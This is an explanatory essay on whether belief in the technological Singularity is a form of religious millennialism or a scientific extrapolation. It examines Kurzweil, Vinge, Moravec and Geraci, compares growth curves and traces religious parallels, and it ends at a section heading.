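# Is Belief in the Singularity Millennial Faith or Scientific Extrapolation?

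## What the Singularity and millennialism mean

The technological Singularity is a predicted time when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Since the 1980s, a succession of engineers and science-fiction writers has argued that this time is near, usually a few decades away. Critics say the prediction restates in technical terms an old religious hope that a perfected world is about to arrive. Proponents reply that they are extending measured trends or reasoning from cause and effect, and that the resemblance to religion doesn't settle whether the prediction is right.

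Both "Singularity" and "millennialism" have several meanings, and part of the quarrel comes from people sliding between them.

### Three claims under one name

In physics and mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or the usual laws stop applying, as inside a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to human history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which they discussed how accelerating technology appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers used the word so loosely that Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He found three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion.

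Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, argues that technological change is accelerating. "The Six Epochs," the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (Kurzweil, 2005). He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He complains that most forecasters project the recent pace of change in a straight line. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of its opening years.

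The event horizon claim comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction novelist. (In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and no signal from inside it can escape.) Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought novelists had run into this problem first. They had once set their wilder fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation soon led to the unknowable. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

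The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one even better than itself.

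The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the same three-way division in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). In their modest forms, the claims are that technology feeds on itself, that smarter minds would make the future stranger, and that smarter minds could build smarter minds. He noted that these support one another but that the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trend to 2099 assumes that people can predict a world full of superhuman minds, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which the strong intelligence-explosion claim rules out. Kurzweil's chapter has this difficulty because it makes a specific prediction about the world beyond the event horizon. He expects the nonbiological part of human thinking to outstrip the unaided brain by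 a factor of trillions of trillions by the end of the century.

Different evidence also bears on each claim. Historical data on growth can count for or against accelerating change. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute the other two claims, since an intelligence explosion would be a new process and might leave no trace in the record beforehand. Machines could even overtake people without acceleration. In the simplest model he describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. When machines overtake people, it looks like a sudden leap because people are bad at distinguishing between low levels of machine ability.

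In practice, writers such as Vinge mix the claims. Vinge based his date for the Singularity on the steady improvement of computer hardware, argued that change would be fast because ever smarter designers would form a feedback loop, and said he could not describe what follows because human understanding is limited. A critic who shows that hardware trends are flattening weakens the case for Vinge's date but still has to answer the feedback argument separately.

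### Millennialism, apocalypticism and "cult"

"Millennialism" comes from the Latin for a thousand years. In the Book of Revelation, Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the last judgment. Scholars first used the word for Christians who expected that reign, but have since applied it much more broadly.

*Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger, 2024) quotes the classic definition of millennialism by Norman Cohn, a historian of revolutionary sects in the Middle Ages and the Reformation. In Cohn's definition, believers expect a salvation that the faithful will enjoy as a group, on this earth, soon and suddenly. It will perfect life rather than merely improve it, and agencies they regard as supernatural will bring it about. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of new religious movements, found groups whose beliefs lacked one or another of these features, so she broadened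 the definition. In her version, millennialism is belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation, on earth or in heaven, in which the faithful will be well and the unpleasant limits of the human condition will disappear. A divine or superhuman agent brings this about, alone or with the help of people who follow a superhuman plan.

The research centre CenSAMM uses a broader definition in its dictionary entry *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), which includes secular movements, especially those that draw on religious themes without saying so. Its examples include strands of Marxism, with their expectation of revolution and collective change, and Nazism, which officially proclaimed a thousand-year Reich at the Nuremberg rally of 1934. In this broad sense, millennialism is the belief that a radically better collective order will soon replace the present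 one, whoever or whatever is supposed to bring the change.

Whether Singularity belief counts as millennialism depends partly on the definition. It fails the last condition of Cohn's definition, because Kurzweil and Vinge expect engineers and machines to do the work and regard neither as supernatural. Kurzweil's version easily fits the broad definition, because he expects people to overcome the limits of their biological bodies and brains within decades and to live as long as they want. Wessinger's wording falls in between. A superintelligent machine is literally a superhuman agent, but it is quite unlike her examples, such as gods, messiahs and hidden spiritual Masters. The broad definition is so easy to meet that meeting it shows little about whether a prediction is reasonable.

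Apocalypticism, which overlaps with millennialism, is the belief that history is about to end in a decisive, foreordained break, after which salvation or ruin may follow. Someone who expects steady reform to produce a perfect society within a generation is a millennialist but not an apocalypticist, while the reverse is true of someone who expects imminent, fated extinction with nothing after it. Some Singularity writers come close to each position. Crockford (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, describes an optimistic version, in which technology brings immortality and a golden age, and a pessimistic one, in which it wipes out the human race. She also reports that the religion scholar Robert Geraci calls the pattern "apocalyptic AI". Vinge described both outcomes in one paper. He called the Singularity inevitable but thought people might still influence how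 it began, so "foreordained" describes only part of his view.

Neither word means "cult", which people usually use to accuse a group of having a domineering leader, isolating its members, or practicing deceit. Millennialism describes what people expect, and its adherents may live ordinary or distinguished lives. Wessinger stresses that many millennial movements harm nobody. She came to the subject through Annie Besant, a British socialist who moved to India and lectured on the coming of a messianic World Teacher. The Indian National Congress elected Besant its president in 1917. People can still use the scholarly terms as insults. CenSAMM notes that liberal writers have used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the left and the right as fanatics.

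### Gradual transformation and sudden break

Christian theology has long distinguished two views of when Christ will return. Premillennialists expect him to return before the thousand years and set up the kingdom himself, while postmillennialists expect him afterward, once people have built the kingdom by following God's plan. Wessinger wanted terms that would work outside Christianity, so she distinguishes catastrophic from progressive millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists believe that society is in decline and that a superhuman agent must destroy it before anything better can come, while progressive millennialists believe that people improve the world by their own work under a superhuman plan.

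People can believe in human progress and also expect a sudden break. Wessinger at first equated "progressive" with "slow and peaceful", until contributors to a volume she edited sent her chapters on Mao's Great Leap Forward, the Khmer Rouge and the Nazis. All three movements believed in progress and tried to force it at terrible speed; about thirty million people starved in the Great Leap Forward alone. She quotes one contributor, Robert Ellwood, on revolution as a rite of "accelerating progress to apocalyptic rate".

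Much Singularity writing combines gradual change with a sudden break. Kurzweil describes a continuous process, the work of many engineers over many years, but says that its result will look like a rupture in history to unenhanced people. Vinge thought that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". The difference affects how people can test the forecast. If transformation comes gradually through human effort, each decade should show a measurable part of it, and a missing part would be early evidence against the forecast. If it comes as a sudden break, the years before may look normal, so their normality is weak evidence against the forecast.

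### Three growth curves

How sudden a change looks depends on how the underlying quantity grows. Three equations cover most of the argument. In each, x is the quantity (such as computing power or knowledge), t is time, dx/dt is the rate at which x grows, and k is a constant.

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx. The bigger x is, the faster it grows, but its percentage growth rate stays constant, so it doubles at regular intervals.

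Logistic growth follows dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where L is a ceiling. When x is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x nears L, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx². Here the percentage rate itself rises with x.

Suppose that x starts at 1, time runs in years, k is 0.1 and the logistic ceiling is 100:

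| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 6.95 | – |
| 50 | 148 | 60 | – |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6 | – |

The hyperbolic column reaches infinity at year 10 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes five years, from 2 to 4 takes two and a half, and from 4 to 8 takes one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings take exactly ten years in total. The exponential column doubles every 6.9 years forever, so it becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

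The exponential and logistic columns differ by only 6 percent after twenty years, and real measurements are often noisier than that. By year 50 the exponential value is about two and a half times the logistic one. Twenty years of data therefore describe past growth well but give very little information about the ceiling, which has to be estimated from other evidence, such as physics or economics. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that cover less than 1 percent of a lake, then double seven more times and cover all of it while the owner is on holiday. The example warns against complacency, but it also has a ceiling, because the doubling has to stop once the lake is full.

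Kurzweil also writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because it grows at a constant percentage rate. Where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, modeled how computers could produce the knowledge that speeds up computers. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) remarked that the model's hyperbolic curve "might be mistaken for exponential" shortly before it shoots to infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that the exponent need not be 2, since any exponent above 1 produces an infinity at some finite date. If x starts at 1 and k is 1, an exponent of 1.1 puts the infinity at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01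 puts it at t = 100. With an exponent of exactly 1, there is no infinity at any finite date. A small change in an assumption about feedback therefore determines whether the equation has a final date.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Kurzweil says that growth rates "will still be finite", and Sandberg reads an infinity in a growth model as a sign that the model stops applying before it reaches that point, much as physicists read the infinities in theories of gravity. For example, several researchers found that the history of world population fitted a hyperbola that would reach infinity at a definite date, but population has fallen below the curve since about 1970. Critics who dismiss the Singularity because nothing physical can become infinite are therefore attacking a claim that its proponents seldom make. But without the infinity, the equation no longer gives a date, so proponents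 need another reason for choosing one.

### Origin, role and support

The dispute over faith and science mixes three questions: where a belief came from, what it does for the people who hold it, and whether the evidence supports it. Annie Besant's career shows how separate the answers can be. In 1913 she announced that a hidden Master named Rishi Agastya had charged her with winning Home Rule for India, so that India could become the spiritual leader of a New Civilization. That was the origin of her campaign, at least by her account. The belief's role is clear from the speeches, volunteers and delegation to London that Wessinger describes. But anyone asking in 1917 whether India would govern itself needed to know about British politics and Indian organisation, and could ignore the Master. India became self-governing in 1947, but the New Civilization did not arrive.

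Similarly, a historian can trace Kurzweil's and Vinge's hopes to the Book of Revelation, and a sociologist can show that their predictions attract money and give engineers a sense of mission. Both can be right whether or not the forecast is sound.

Where a belief comes from sometimes affects how well it is supported, because it can influence which evidence people collect. Sandberg, who takes the idea of a Singularity seriously, warns that people easily pick data points that fit their expectations, intentionally or not, and that those already inclined to believe in one type of singularity are the most likely to build models of it. If a wish for transcendence has biased a graph in this way, a critic can find the bias by examining the choice of points, without knowing anything about the believer's religion.

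## The case that Singularity belief is a form of millennialism

Almost any hope for a much better society fits the broad definition of millennialism, so critics who want the label to be informative have to show a closer match. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) argues that popular science books about robots and AI provide one, because they combine scientific research with the outlook of ancient Jews and Christians who expected God to end the present age.

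The case has three versions. Geraci argues mainly that Singularity belief has the same structure as apocalyptic religion. Other scholars argue that it descends from particular religious thinkers, or that it functions as a religion by comforting people, lending authority to leaders, winning recruits and attracting money. Each version needs its own evidence, because two beliefs can share a structure by coincidence, and a belief that comforts people may have no religious origins.

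### Five parallels

In 2008 Geraci named three features of early apocalypticism: alienation within the world, longing for a new, heavenly world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He expanded the argument in a book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) also discusses dualism and a preordained course of history. Geraci's religious sources include the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters, and three Jewish works that most Bibles leave out (2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch). His main technical sources are Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*.

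Dualism is the loosest of the five parallels. Ancient apocalyptic writers divided the world between God and the forces of evil, which make good people suffer for now. Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci reads them, divide it between the mind, which has value, and the body, which holds the mind back. But the ancient division is moral, and it doesn't put the body on the side of evil. Paul expected the resurrected dead to have bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil's complaint that flesh is slow and perishable is more practical than moral.

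Alienation is a closer parallel. The ancient texts offered hope to people who felt that evil dominated the world. Moravec and Kurzweil feel trapped by biology, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. Moravec wrote that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about a person's death. Geraci calls this mood despair, which is a strong word for two authors who expect to escape, but the ancient writers also combined misery about the present with confidence about the future.

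In the ancient texts, God then defeats evil and sets up a transcendent kingdom purified of it. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, intelligent machines and uploaded human minds live in cyberspace, spread across the universe and turn it into an enormous thinking computer, which Kurzweil describes as the universe waking up. The order of events is also similar. Moravec expects robots to give people an Eden-like life of "comfortable tribalism" before people leave biology behind. In Revelation, the thousand-year reign on earth comes before the new heaven and new earth.

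The closest parallel is the promise of a new body. Ancient writers held that sin taints human beings, who therefore need glorified, angelic bodies to live in God's kingdom for ever. Moravec and Kurzweil offer uploading, the hypothetical copying of a human mind into a computer. The copy would start out in a robot body but might later do without a physical one. Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expect powerful computers to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Because they regard a person as a pattern, they think a good enough replica would be that person. *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (Tirosh-Samuelson, 2012) notes that Kurzweil speculated in *Rolling Stone* about using technology to resurrect his father.

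However, not everyone in the group wants a new body. Geraci points out that the cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't involve uploading, so someone can accept an intelligence explosion without accepting anything like resurrection.

Finally, the ancient writers believed that God had ordained these events in advance. Moravec and Kurzweil give that role to evolution. Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one case of his law of accelerating returns. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis has suggested that the laws of physics may lead to supremely intelligent machines. In an interview for Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci described this change as replacing God with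 "your pick of cosmic science laws". Calling an event inevitable isn't religious in itself, since astronomers say the same of eclipses. The parallel counts against Kurzweil only if his law is much weaker than the laws astronomers use.

### Evangelicals and the "rapture of the nerds"

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Singularity writers with modern evangelicals rather than ancient believers. His main example was Hal Lindsey, whose bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, gave a timetable for the end of the world. Lindsey thought the last events might come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. The Rapture, when believers rise to meet Christ in the air, would come first, followed by seven years of tribulation, Christ's thousand-year reign and a remade universe. Kurzweil also expects a transformation of the universe that begins within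 a generation and passes through stages he describes in advance.

In Tirosh-Samuelson's summary of the comparison, evangelicals and futurists disagree about how far people can control the process. In Lindsey's account, people can do little except believe, while in Kurzweil's they build the machines that start the transformation, though superhuman intelligence finishes it.

The Rapture is also the source of skeptics' favorite joke about the Singularity. The Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod used a version of it, "the Rapture for nerds", in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. The better-known form is "the rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross made the title of a 2012 novel. Geraci had already discussed both men as writers who make the Singularity familiar to readers without cheering for it. In one of Stross's books, machines use uploaded human minds as currency.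 Computer scientists also make the comparison. Geraci quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who found Singularity books as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures in evangelical bookshops. The joke works because it combines a real likeness with mockery of people who expect to be saved, but the mockery is not evidence that their belief is millennialist.

### Did Geraci choose the parallels afterwards?

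Anyone who compares two large bodies of writing will find similarities and can decide afterwards which ones to count. Geraci concedes part of this objection. He writes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, though looking back we can see how the desire arose from apocalyptic traditions. His account therefore explains the desire in hindsight, and such explanations are easy to produce.

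A stricter test would fix the list of features first and then score many forecasts against it, including mundane ones. The campaign to eradicate smallpox might score surprisingly high. Its organizers found the existing world intolerable, expected to rid it of an ancient evil within about a decade, and altered people's bodies through vaccination to do it. The score should also count missing features. Ancient apocalypses usually include a last judgment that separates the righteous from the wicked, which is not among Geraci's five parallels.

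In his defense, Geraci took his list from the study of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, so he didn't invent it to fit robots. Some of the matches are also too specific to appear in every hopeful forecast, such as the promise to raise the dead, which the smallpox campaign never made. The parallels make a good case that Moravec's and Kurzweil's whole vision, with uploading and a thinking universe, resembles an apocalypse, but a much weaker case that the same is true of simply predicting that machines will become more intelligent than people.

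### Descent from religious thinkers

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology as a whole has millenarian roots. According to The New York Review of Books' account of the book, a verse in Daniel led readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to believe that advancing knowledge was a sign of the approaching millennium. Noble's key figure was Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who promoted organized research. Ali (2019) reports in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* that Noble and other writers trace these roots further back, to the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore. Joachim divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, which encouraged people to think of history as progress toward a spiritual age.

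A genealogy that broad covers vaccines and steam engines as much as uploading. If it discredits the Singularity, it also discredits most of modern engineering. Critics therefore need to trace a line of descent to Singularity writers in particular.

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox ascetic, is a promising starting point for tracing Singularity belief to religion. He wanted humanity to unite in the common task of raising the dead and regulating the universe by scientific means. Tirosh-Samuelson describes his influence on leading scientists in Russian space exploration and on the Russian Transhumanist Association, which adopted his view in its declaration. (Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human life and ability.) But she concedes that Kurzweil, the most famous Singularity writer, may not have known Fedorov's theology in detail,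 so the documented influence does not extend to him.

Critics have also linked Kurzweil to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist who tried to reconcile evolution with Catholic faith. Teilhard believed that evolution was moving toward a divine cosmic consciousness, which he called the Omega Point. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, finds an almost exact overlap between Teilhard's six stages and Kurzweil's six epochs:

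| Stage | Teilhard | Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The earth | Physics and chemistry |
| 2 | Life | Life |
| 3 | Brains | Brains |
| 4 | Humankind | Technology |
| 5 | A shared sphere of thought around the earth | The Singularity |
| 6 | Cosmic consciousness | The universe "wakes up" |

The first three rows are weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who summarizes natural history will put matter before life and life before brains. The two accounts differ noticeably in the fourth and fifth rows, and only the last row is a striking match. Wiley says that *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions Teilhard, and he finds the omission telling because people in Silicon Valley were talking about Teilhard in the 1990s. But we'd also expect an author who hadn't borrowed anything from Teilhard to leave him out.

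Transhumanism has both religious and secular roots. The biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word in 1957, had earlier written *Religion without Revelation*, and Tirosh-Samuelson finds his vision remarkably similar to Teilhard's. She also names two of Huxley's friends, the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, as a main inspiration for the movement. Both belonged to the Communist Party of Great Britain. Tracing transhumanism to them suggests a secular origin, although scholars have classed strands of Marxism as millenarian too.

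Similar hopes might also arise independently. Tirosh-Samuelson quotes Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist who wants the movement to define itself as a religion. Jordan attributes the similarities to "commonalities in fundamental human ambitions, desires, and longing". People who have never read Revelation also fear death, and that fear may lead them to similar hopes.

### Robots in Japan

Geraci's comparison with Japan is relevant to Jordan's explanation, because a universal longing should produce much the same vision of robots everywhere. In Shinto, the spiritual power called *kami* can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees, rocks and people. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and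 it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. He has also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever become conscious, so his view is very different from Moravec's prediction.

These cases have plain religious associations, but nobody is trying to escape the body. Tirosh-Samuelson adds that Japanese engineers favor human-shaped robots because separating mind from body makes little sense in Japanese spirituality, while American engineers have tended to avoid the human form. Geraci concludes that religion directly affects how a culture produces and receives technology, and that Westerners could tell other stories about intelligent machines.

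The evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. Japan and the United States also differ in their labor markets, popular fiction and military spending, any of which might affect how people feel about robots, and Geraci himself asks for considerably more data. But the comparison does show that people can spend decades building and thinking about robots without wanting to become one. Uploading is therefore an additional idea that some robot-builders have adopted, and its origin still needs explaining.

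### What the belief does for believers

Tirosh-Samuelson says that whether transhumanism works like a religion depends on how one defines religion. Scholars' usual lists include supernatural beings, prayer, ritual, a moral code and a community with a shared way of life. Transhumanists have no supernatural beings or prayer, but she argues that they have doctrines, authoritative texts, leaders and a story that gives history a direction, and that the movement offers meaning and seeks converts. She describes Kurzweil as a charismatic leader with a personal cult. She also expects transhumanists to develop rituals eventually, which implies that they had few in 2012.

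Geraci uses a broader definition from the historian of religions David Chidester, for whom religion is the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition easily covers transhumanism, but it also covers many novels. Chidester also coined the phrase "authentic fake" for a fraudulent set of practices that still gives people real community and purpose. Geraci applies the phrase to the followers of Moravec and Kurzweil.

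A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked members to send messages about the Singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, by 20:45 at the latest. It called 2045 "our deadline for the Singularity" and told members that greater awareness would make the event come sooner. The sacred number, monthly observance and duty to spread the word all resemble religion. But the group's page doesn't show how many people sent the messages, or whether the organizers were partly joking about the hour. Political campaigns also hold monthly days of action. The group is evidence that some believers have behaved this way, but it is almost no evidence about the engineers and researchers who expect machine intelligence to overtake ours.

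Geraci has better evidence that the belief brings authority and money. Singularity University opened at NASA's Ames Research Park with funding from Google and several entrepreneurs, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional committee cited him in a 2007 report that discussed the Singularity. Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with getting Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research, but he doesn't separate their influence from that of the bill's other supporters.

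Some of Geraci's findings suggest that Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas had limited influence. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed either man's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the relevant books, but the survey recruited people through hobbyist sites, and reading a book isn't the same as believing it. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity in 2008, most of the contributors thought it was far off or impossible. Geraci still takes the report as a sign of growing influence because the editors thought the subject worth the space, but by that reasoning even criticism is evidence of influence.

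### Race and Islam

Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, accepts much of Geraci's account but thinks it leaves out race. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are. He found only two references to race in the works by Geraci he consulted. He argues that Europeans built a common Christian identity partly by fighting Muslims, and that their apocalyptic tradition included Muslim enemies. Joachim of Fiore saw the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Christopher Columbus, who held Joachim's views, thought he had a mission to free Jerusalem from the infidels. Geraci cites Noble on technology in the war against the Antichrist without saying whom Christians had in mind as the enemy.

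Ali also suggests, more ambitiously, that the prospect of transhuman beings and the talk of AI as a threat to human survival help maintain white dominance as other people contest it. He argues that as people whom Europeans once classed as less than human win recognition as human, the transhuman becomes a new rank above them. His evidence includes the movement's mostly white, male and Western membership. He says racial anxiety contributes to the movement but is not its only cause.

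The criticism of Geraci's omissions is persuasive. The larger claim needs evidence about motives, which demographic figures can't supply because many other Western technical communities have a similar makeup. Geraci has welcomed the criticism. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book on AI in India and the United States, he writes that apocalyptic thinking permeated medieval Europe, especially as Europeans engaged with Muslims.

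### The thesis in today's AI industry

More recent writers have extended the comparison beyond Moravec and Kurzweil. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, describes a few people who make the connection themselves. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money, over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and in 2023 announced a revival that he said had a "couple thousand people". Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity were the same thing to him.

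Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks that technologists fall back on religious patterns because people evolved those patterns to cope with anxiety about death and the future. He finds a version of hell in a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted on the forum LessWrong. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that tortures people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. This resembles the last judgment, which Geraci's list lacks. But the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the idea, so it is a poor example of a creed.

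Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, applies Geraci's work to the futurists' "more contemporary emissaries", who, in Thelot's summary, tell the public that technology will mend a broken world, extend the body's life and free the mind from the body. Thelot also compares the ultimate trial that some who fear AI expect from superintelligent machines to the last great crisis in Jewish tradition, which the armies of Gog and Magog bring before the messiah's redemption.

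This helps the thesis cover pessimists, but it also makes it harder to refute. If hopes for AI count as visions of heaven and fears count as the trial before heaven, almost any strong opinion about AI will look apocalyptic. Similarities in public language also don't show whether such beliefs affect what AI companies build. Finding that out would require studying how the companies make decisions.

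### What Geraci concludes about truth

In 2010 Geraci mostly set aside the question of whether the predictions were right. He thought they mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect how the public sees robots and which research gets funded.

He took a position in a 2018 essay for CenSAMM. He noted that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, and he thought the parallels with religious prophecy made immortal robot bodies less likely. But he granted that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike earlier prophets, can measure and chart technical progress, which he called "more promising" than relying on a vision in the night. He objected that such charts can't allow for surprises, that they neglect economic limits, and that exponential growth can't continue forever.

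Geraci was most doubtful about the leap from the products of the day to godlike machines, which he thought Moravec's and Kurzweil's supporters had not properly addressed. At the time, Kurzweil was leading a team at Google working on software that suggested quick replies to emails. Geraci wrote for CenSAMM that even if a machine could answer all our emails, the reason might only be that we had come to expect less of one another's messages.

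He also wrote that Moravec's vision looked little closer in 2018 than it had in the 1980s. He wrote this before the AI systems of 2023–2026, so it isn't an assessment of them, and suggested email replies no longer fairly represent what machines can do. Software that answers questions or writes programs is evidence about machine intelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone can copy a human mind into a computer, which was the other part of Moravec's vision.

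## Kurzweil's and Moravec's reply that the forecast rests on measured trends

Geraci thought that charts of technical progress gave Kurzweil and Moravec an advantage over earlier prophets. Kurzweil goes much further, saying that he based his forecast on the charts and that religion had no influence on it.

At the 2008 Singularity Summit, an editor named John Heylin asked Kurzweil whether the Singularity had become a religious movement within science. According to *Ray Kurzweil: The Singularity is Not a Religion* (2008), Kurzweil conceded that some people were looking for a rapture, but said the idea had come from "over 30 years of technology trends research". He also thought some of the resemblance to religion was real, because technology in general lets people get past their limitations and the Singularity would do some of what religions had tried to do, such as put off death. He thought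 people persuaded themselves that death was good because they had no rational means of preventing it.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity* (2001), a piece for the website Edge, describes how his research began. As an inventor, he came to believe that most inventors fail because of bad timing. Their devices work, but the market isn't ready for them. So he began to model trends in computing and other technologies to estimate what would be affordable by the time he finished a product. Later he extended the same models decades ahead.

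He was blunter in the 2011 New York Times article *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite*, telling the paper by e-mail that any comparison with religion was "incorrect". He argued that religions arose in pre-scientific times and rest on faith, while his thesis rests on a detailed scientific analysis of the history of technology.

The remark about pre-scientific times doesn't help Kurzweil much. Scientology dates from the 1950s, and new religions often borrow the language of science, which is what critics accuse Singularity writers of doing. His story about inventing is better, because it explains why he collected the data. Still, an inventor who misjudges the price of memory chips finds out within a few years and loses money, whereas a forecast for the middle of the century gets no such correction.

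The best reply is Kurzweil's admission that belief in the Singularity partly resembles religious faith. Whether engineers can deliver an escape from death doesn't depend on whether priests also promise one, but the wish for it could still bias his judgment. The Times article quotes him saying in the film *Transcendent Man* that thoughts of mortality bring "profoundly sad and lonely feelings", so he goes back to thinking about how he isn't going to die.

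### His own religious language

Kurzweil doesn't always keep religion and forecasting apart. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls a Unitarian church that spent six months studying each religion. He also remembers his grandfather describing Leonardo manuscripts as if he had touched the work of God. Kurzweil says the religion of his childhood was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". Later in the book, he calls the freeing of thought from its biological limits an essentially spiritual undertaking. When Bill Gates compares his optimism to religious faith, in a dialogue included in the book, Kurzweil answers that people need a new religion. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Jaron Lanier used the same words as an insult, telling the journalist David Kushner that the Singularity was "a new religion" and a kooky one.

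Much of this language concerns how valuable the predicted future would be, which can't be measured. Kurzweil made this distinction himself in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), his reply to an essay by Lanier. He wrote that no instrument can detect whether another being is conscious, so there is a role for "philosophy, which we sometimes call religion". Someone can consistently measure the price of computers and treat the value of a thinking machine as a spiritual question.

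Kurzweil's talk of destiny is harder to excuse, because it is a claim about what will happen. He told Edge that ever faster progress was part of our destiny and "part of the destiny of evolution". Someone who believes that may treat a decade with no growth in the measured trends as a temporary delay.

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, told the Times that Kurzweil had faith in the traditional sense, because he never doubted and had an answer for every objection. But those answers could still be good. The New Atlantis (2009) made a more useful complaint in its report on that year's Singularity Summit, which said that Kurzweil answered common misconceptions but not his smartest critics. His exchanges with Lanier and Kelly are a fairer test of his method.

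### The law and the price of computing

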